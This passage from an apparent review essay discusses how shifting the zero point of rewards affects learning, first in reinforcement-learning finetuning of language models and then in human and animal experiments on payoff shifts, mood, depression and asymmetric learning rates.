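Punishing D raises A's probability by more than eight percentage points. D had only one point to lose, so most of the increase comes from B and C. Each unpunished answer's score rises in proportion to its probability, so the most common answer's score rises the most. Punishing A instead spreads its probability among the other answers.

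*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, likewise traces the effect to "easy negatives", wrong answers to which the model already assigns low probability. An on-policy learner is seldom trained on these because it seldom generates them, but a learner trained on old answers may see them constantly. This could help explain why the models in Arnal and colleagues' experiment lost their variety, since penalizing a mistake the model had already stopped making would strengthen whatever answer it currently favored.

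In a network, the effects also reach other questions. Ren and Sutherland break down the effect of one small update into three factors, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out:

- how hard the update pushes on each score for the question it came from
- how much the two questions depend on the same weights in the network, so that a change for one changes the other
- how the softmax turns the changed scores into changed probabilities, so that some answers lose what others gain.

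Punishing a wrong solution to one problem can make right solutions to another less likely if they share most of their steps. Zhu and colleagues note that the policy gradient limits this damage because it hardly changes the probability of a token the model is almost certain to write. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret, who found that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

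### What this means for the large-world objection

Generalisation alone does not stop a constant from cancelling. If the constant's average push on one question is zero, then for small steps its average effect on every other question is also zero. But each update uses only eight of the vast number of answers the model could write to a question, and a positive constant strengthens those eight at the expense of the rest.

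How much this matters depends on what the model is learning. One pass through 7,500 problems with eight answers each produces 60,000 answers. The random effects of the constant can average out over all 60,000 when the model is learning a skill that helps with most of the problems, such as checking the arithmetic, but over only eight when it is learning to choose between two good solutions to one problem. We would therefore expect a shift to have little effect on the model's general ability and a much larger effect on the variety of its answers. The larger model in Zhu and colleagues' study fit this pattern, with similar results on one try and a clear difference on 256. The smaller model didn't, because success-only training failed to improve it even on one try.

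The sceptic's claim that a shift could break learning altogether therefore has strong support for learners that use old answers, but only suggestive support for fully on-policy ones, because none of these experiments changes only the constant. A direct test would score the same model's right and wrong answers 1 and 0 in one group of runs, 0 and −1 in another, and perhaps 11 and 10 in a third. It would use new answers for every update, include every answer whatever its reward, and leave out the division by length, the limits on each token and the subtraction of an average. If the commenter is right, the groups should become more alike as training continues, including on problems they didn't train on. If the sceptic is right, the groups should still differ on those problems even after they all do equally well on the training problems.

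Even this test would be easier than the world the sceptic had in mind. Before Zhu and colleagues trained it, the larger model could already solve 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 tries, so it mostly had to choose more reliably among answers it already gave. On AIME, it failed to solve 16 of the 30 problems in 256 tries. On problems like those, success-only training has no correct answers to reinforce, and failure-only training provides only the information that each answer was wrong.

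## Evidence from people and animals

The commenter on Ngo's note thought that people have a built-in zero point, which evolved to keep learning efficient and which they adjust imperfectly to their own lives. On this hypothesis, mildly depressed people experience everything as slightly worse than they should, mildly manic people experience everything as slightly better, and both learn a little more slowly. In the terms used here, the depressed person's k is too low, which is the same as a zero point that is too high.

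We can check several predictions of this hypothesis separately. Adding a constant to all of someone's payoffs should change how fast they learn. The same payoff should encourage a person who is used to less and discourage one who is used to more. Depression should lower the value people place on everything by about the same amount, without making them care less about the differences between things.

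### Adding a constant to people's payoffs

Bereby-Meyer and Erev (1998), in *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser*, asked 42 students to predict 500 times whether a computer would show blue or red. One colour came up 70% of the time, so the best strategy was to choose it every time. One group gained 4 points for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A second gained 2 or lost 2, and a third gained nothing or lost 4. The groups with lower payoffs started with more points, so the same predictions earned the same money in every group.

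After 100 or 200 tries at this task, people tend to match probabilities, choosing the common colour about 70% of the time, and they improve only gradually after that. The students in this experiment also improved over the 500 tries, but those who could only gain chose the common colour significantly less often than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

In *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999) then moved the payoffs further from zero. Of 28 new students, half gained 6 or 2 points and half lost 2 or 6. This eight-point difference between the new groups had no significant effect. Together, they did about as well as the earlier group that could only gain, and significantly worse than the other two earlier groups.

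| Payoff if right, if wrong | Average payoff for the common colour, the rare colour | How often each colour brings a loss | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 4.8, 3.2 | Never, never | Slower |
| 4, 0 | 2.8, 1.2 | Never, never | Slower |
| 2, −2 | 0.8, −0.8 | 30%, 70% | Faster |
| 0, −4 | −1.2, −2.8 | 30%, 70% | Faster |
| −2, −6 | −3.2, −4.8 | Always, always | Slower |

The gap between the colours is 1.6 in every row, so people's learning depends on where zero is. But the pattern doesn't match noise that grows with the square of the shift. For a policy-gradient learner with even shares and a zero fixed at no gain and no loss, the variance of each push is 0.84 in the middle row, 1.84 in the rows on either side of it, and 4.84 in the outer rows. If people learned this way, they should have learned as slowly with 0 and −4 as with 4 and 0, and much more slowly with 6 and 2. Neither happened,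 although groups of 14 are small and the students varied a lot.

The students also saw which colour came up, so they knew what the other choice would have earned. A learner that used both outcomes equally would not have shown the shift, so the students presumably gave more weight to the outcome they received.

Bereby-Meyer and Erev compared seven models of learning with their results. The best one closely resembles the commenter's hypothesis. Each option has a score, and its share is its score divided by the total, without exponentials. The learner subtracts a reference point from each payoff and adds the result to the scores. The reference point starts at zero and moves 1% of the way towards each payoff above it and 2% of the way towards each payoff below it. With payoffs of 4 and 0, wrong guesses don't weaken the colour the student chose at first, so learning is slow. With settings from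 earlier experiments, the model's predictions were off by about 4 percentage points from the students' choice rates. The best of the other models was off by about 5 even after being fitted to these data, and none of the others reproduced the difference between the groups.

However, this model predicts a large difference between the top and bottom rows of the table, and Erev and colleagues didn't find one. They also point out that, with payoffs of 104 and 100, the model would still choose almost at random after 500 tries, even if one colour always came up. To test whether people start from zero only when zero is a possible payoff, they added 50 rounds that paid nothing whatever the student chose. Gains and losses still produced similar learning.

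One of their revised models lets the reference point move faster when payoffs are consistently far from it. Another learns the average payoff of each option, without a moving reference point, but can also follow the rule "choose whichever option has brought fewer losses". As the third column of the table shows, this rule is useful only in the two rows where students learned faster. In the other rows, both colours bring losses equally often. The model with this rule fitted the prediction tasks best, while the model with the faster reference point did better on a set of twelve earlier games.

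The models differ on whether the shift affects only the speed of learning. In the model with a moving reference point, the effect eventually disappears as the reference point catches up and the learner forgets its early experiences, but in the model with the rule about losses it is permanent. With the settings that Erev and colleagues fitted, the learner in the second model ends up choosing the common colour about 93% of the time when losses are uninformative and about 96% when they are informative. Five hundred tries are too few to tell which model is right.

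Erev and colleagues also tested the shift in a two-player game where each player's chance of winning depended on both players' choices. Fifty-six students played in pairs, for payoffs of either 1 and 0 or 0.5 and −0.5. Those who could lose points chose the option with the better record 67.9% of the time, against 63.2% for those who couldn't. The difference is small, and is significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test.

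### A different zero for each situation

A 1928 experiment with monkeys is evidence that the zero point moves. Bereby-Meyer and Erev describe how Tinklepaugh trained the monkeys on a simple task, rewarding some with bananas and others with lettuce. Both groups learned quickly. But when a monkey used to bananas received lettuce instead, its accuracy fell rapidly, so the lettuce worked like a punishment even though it had been a reward for the other group.

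Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, studied how people's reference points adapt. In each of four sessions, 28 people chose between symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In some pairs, one symbol won 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In other pairs, the symbols lost 50 cents with the same probabilities. The rest of the time, people neither won nor lost money. For half the pairs, people saw only the result of their choice, and for the other half they also saw the result for the symbol they hadn't chosen.

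Participants learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to win. This is surprising if they valued outcomes on a fixed scale, because avoiding a loss earns nothing, which gives little reason to repeat a choice. Palminteri and colleagues found that a model with a separate reference point for each pair of symbols explained the choices better. If participants choose both symbols in a pair equally often, the average result is +25 cents for a winning pair and −25 cents for a losing pair. Relative to these averages, winning 50 cents and losing nothing are both worth +25 cents, so the two tasks become identical.

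This solution has a drawback, which appeared when people chose between symbols in new pairs. A symbol that won 25% of the time was worth +12.5 cents on average, and one that lost 25% of the time was worth −12.5 cents. But the first had been the worse symbol in its original pair, and the second had been the better one. Among the symbols for which people had seen both outcomes, they chose the second kind more often than the first across all the new pairings. The values people learned weren't entirely relative, however. They still preferred the best winning symbols to the best losing ones, although they had chosen both about equally often while learning.

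These results support the idea that people adjust their zero point, but they suggest that it adjusts separately for each situation, and quickly, since each pair appeared only 24 times per session. The sceptic can also cite them as a good example of a shift that affects generalisation. People can learn which symbol is better in every pair they have met and still choose badly between symbols from different pairs, because they learned each value from a different zero. The final test gave no feedback, so we don't know how soon they would have corrected the mistake.

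The equal learning from wins and losses also seems to conflict with the slow learning of the students who could only gain. The results may differ because each student had only one kind of payoff, whereas Palminteri and colleagues mixed winning and losing pairs. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (2026) reports that people learn better from rewards when punishments occur in the same setting. The losing pairs may therefore have helped people learn the winning ones.

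### Mood as a record of surprises

If people measure rewards against what they expect, mood may be a running summary of how often rewards have exceeded their expectations. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) describes a family of models in which mood is a "representation of momentum". Mood in these models responds to reward prediction errors (the reward someone receives minus the reward they expected), so it comes to track whether rewards are increasing or decreasing.

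Suppose your expectation moves a tenth of the way towards each day's reward. If rewards rise by 1 every day, your expectation settles 10 below them, and that gap is a pleasant surprise each day. If rewards then stop rising, the surprise shrinks to about 1.2 after 20 days, although you are now better off than ever. On this account, a good mood is a sign that your zero point is still below your current rewards. The commenter instead treats mood as a change in the zero point itself.

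Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, separated the usual level of people's mood from its response to surprises. Of the 2,043 people in their five experiments, 1,142 played a gambling game, including 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. The players repeatedly chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely results, and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. Because depression and anxiety often occur together, Wang and colleagues used questionnaires to divide the symptoms into those shared by both, those specific to depression and those specific to anxiety.

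In both the general samples and the patients, people with more of the shared distress had a lower baseline mood, and people with more of the symptoms specific to depression reacted less to surprises, good or bad. The second correlation was about −0.22 among the patients, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the differences between them. People with more of the symptoms specific to anxiety reacted more strongly, but this result was weaker and didn't appear among the patients.

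So depression may combine a lower level of mood with a weaker response to events. Only the lower level resembles the commenter's shift, and even that is indirect evidence, because the players already knew the odds and had nothing to learn. A person can feel worse in general without treating each reward as smaller when learning from it.

### Two ways to find life less rewarding

Weaker sensitivity to reward shrinks the gaps between options, unlike a shift. If two options are worth 3 and 2, halving someone's sensitivity makes them worth 1.5 and 1, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.5. The growth equation for two actions implies that this person then takes twice as long on average to reach any given preference.

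Weaker sensitivity should slow learning in every setting, but a zero point that is too high should do the most harm where outcomes are already bad, because it moves them further from zero. It might help where all outcomes are good.

Vandendriessche, Demmou and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual influence of reinforcement learning performance of depression*, made this comparison with 30 patients in a major depressive episode and 26 similar people without depression. Everyone chose between two options in a rich setting, where both had a positive average value, and in a poor setting, where both had a negative average value. The people without depression learned similarly in both settings, but the patients learned less in the poor one. We would expect this if the patients' zero point was too high. It also fits the result from the earlier students, whose learning slowed when the payoffs fell from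 0 and −4 to −2 and −6. But Vandendriessche and colleagues instead propose that the patients learned faster from bad surprises than from good ones.

Larger reviews find that depression impairs learning a little, as the commenter supposed. *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) combined 48 studies and found small to medium impairments in reinforcement learning and a larger one in reward bias, the tendency to favour a response that is rewarded more often. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) gives the review's estimates as 0.35 standard deviations for learning and 0.64 for reward bias.

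That paper's own experiment found no general impairment in people prone to anhedonia (a reduced ability to feel pleasure). *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* (2025) likewise found no significant relation between young people's learning rates and their symptoms of depression or anhedonia. *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025) reports small effects, but its task gave only rewards, so it can't show whether learning from punishment differs.

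A small average impairment could come from a misplaced zero point, but also from weaker sensitivity, poorer attention or a different strategy. Only studies that vary the setting, like that of Vandendriessche and colleagues, can distinguish a misplaced zero point from weaker sensitivity. None of these studies tests the claim about mania.

### Learning faster from good surprises or from bad ones

A learning rate is the fraction of a surprise that someone adds to their estimate. If people have different learning rates for good and bad surprises, this might look like a shift in the zero point. Suppose an option succeeds with probability q, a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Let g be the learning rate for good surprises and b the rate for bad ones. The estimate stops moving, on average, when the rises balance the falls, which happens at

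estimate = gq / [gq + b(1 − q)]

If g and b are equal, the estimate is simply q. The table shows what happens when one is twice the other.

| True chances of success | Estimates if g is twice b | Gap | Estimates if b is twice g | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% | 0.95, 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.82, 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 40%, 10% | 0.57, 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.25, 0.05 | 0.20 |

The true gap is 0.30 in both rows. Someone who learns faster from bad surprises underestimates everything, as if they had the wrong zero point, and finds it harder to tell poor options apart. This could explain why the depressed patients struggled in the poor setting. But the people without depression had the opposite bias, so by the same reasoning they should have learned better in the poor setting than in the rich one, and they didn't.

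Healthy people often learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, which psychologists call positivity bias. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) suggests that this bias can help people whose choices are erratic by making the better option stand out more. In simulations for *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025), learners with a stronger positivity bias chose the better option more often. The relation was strongest when the options succeeded 40% and 10% of the time, where the bias should help according to the formula. But the bias also helped when they succeeded 80% and 20% of the time, so it can't help only by widening the gap between the options. With those chances, making g twice b would narrow the gap from 0.60 to 0.56.

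The bias can also make someone permanently prefer a worse option. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 45%. If g is twice b, the learner's estimate for the second settles at 0.62, so the learner prefers it even after trying both many times. Adding the same constant to all the rewards doesn't correct this, because once expectations have caught up, every surprise is the same size as before. The bias depends on whether a reward is better or worse than expected, regardless of whether the reward itself is positive or negative.

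Researchers disagree about how well they can measure these learning rates. Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, collected 27 studies of 3,085 people, including 1,242 patients. They first combined the published estimates and found no significant difference in how fast patients and controls learn from punishment. They then used each person's fitted model to simulate choices on five new tasks, and fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. This time, the patients' punishment learning rates were 0.107 standard deviations higher than the controls'.

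This is a very small difference. If the rates follow bell curves, a randomly chosen patient has a higher rate than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time. The reported margin of error is only 0.001 because so many choices were simulated, but simulating more choices doesn't add patients. Any errors in the original models also carry over into the simulations. Pike and Robinson found that separate learning rates were hard to recover from tasks in which rewards and punishments weren't independent.

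*Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety* (2025) found higher punishment learning rates in people who had had an anxiety disorder. But *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* (2024) warns that researchers may mistake differences in strategy for differences in learning rates. For example, a person who always avoids the option that has just failed will seem to learn very quickly from punishment.

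### Separate systems that work together

Drug studies provide better evidence that reward and punishment involve different mechanisms. *Differential Associations of Dopamine and Serotonin With Reward and Punishment Processes* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 102 placebo-controlled studies of healthy volunteers. Drugs that act on dopamine improved reward learning or sensitivity by 0.26 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on how people responded to punishment. Drugs that act on serotonin improved punishment learning or sensitivity by 0.32 standard deviations. The serotonin estimate is much less certain, with a range from 0.05 to 0.59. Serotonin drugs also had no significant effect across all the measures of punishment combined.

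If the brain handled reward and punishment as a single number, it would be hard to explain why a drug improves how it handles one but not the other. Moving the zero point on a single scale doesn't obviously produce this pattern. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* (2017) describes another difference, a built-in tendency to act when we expect a reward and to hold back when we expect a punishment. This would help someone who has to press a button to win money but hinder someone who has to press it to avoid a loss, even if pressing is better than waiting by the same amount for both.

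However, the brain doesn't keep the two systems entirely separate. When Palminteri and colleagues showed people only the result of their own choice, wins activated the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, while losses activated the anterior insula. When people could also see the result of the other choice, the striatum responded to avoiding a loss and the insula stopped responding to losses. Which system responds to an avoided loss can therefore depend on what people can compare it with.
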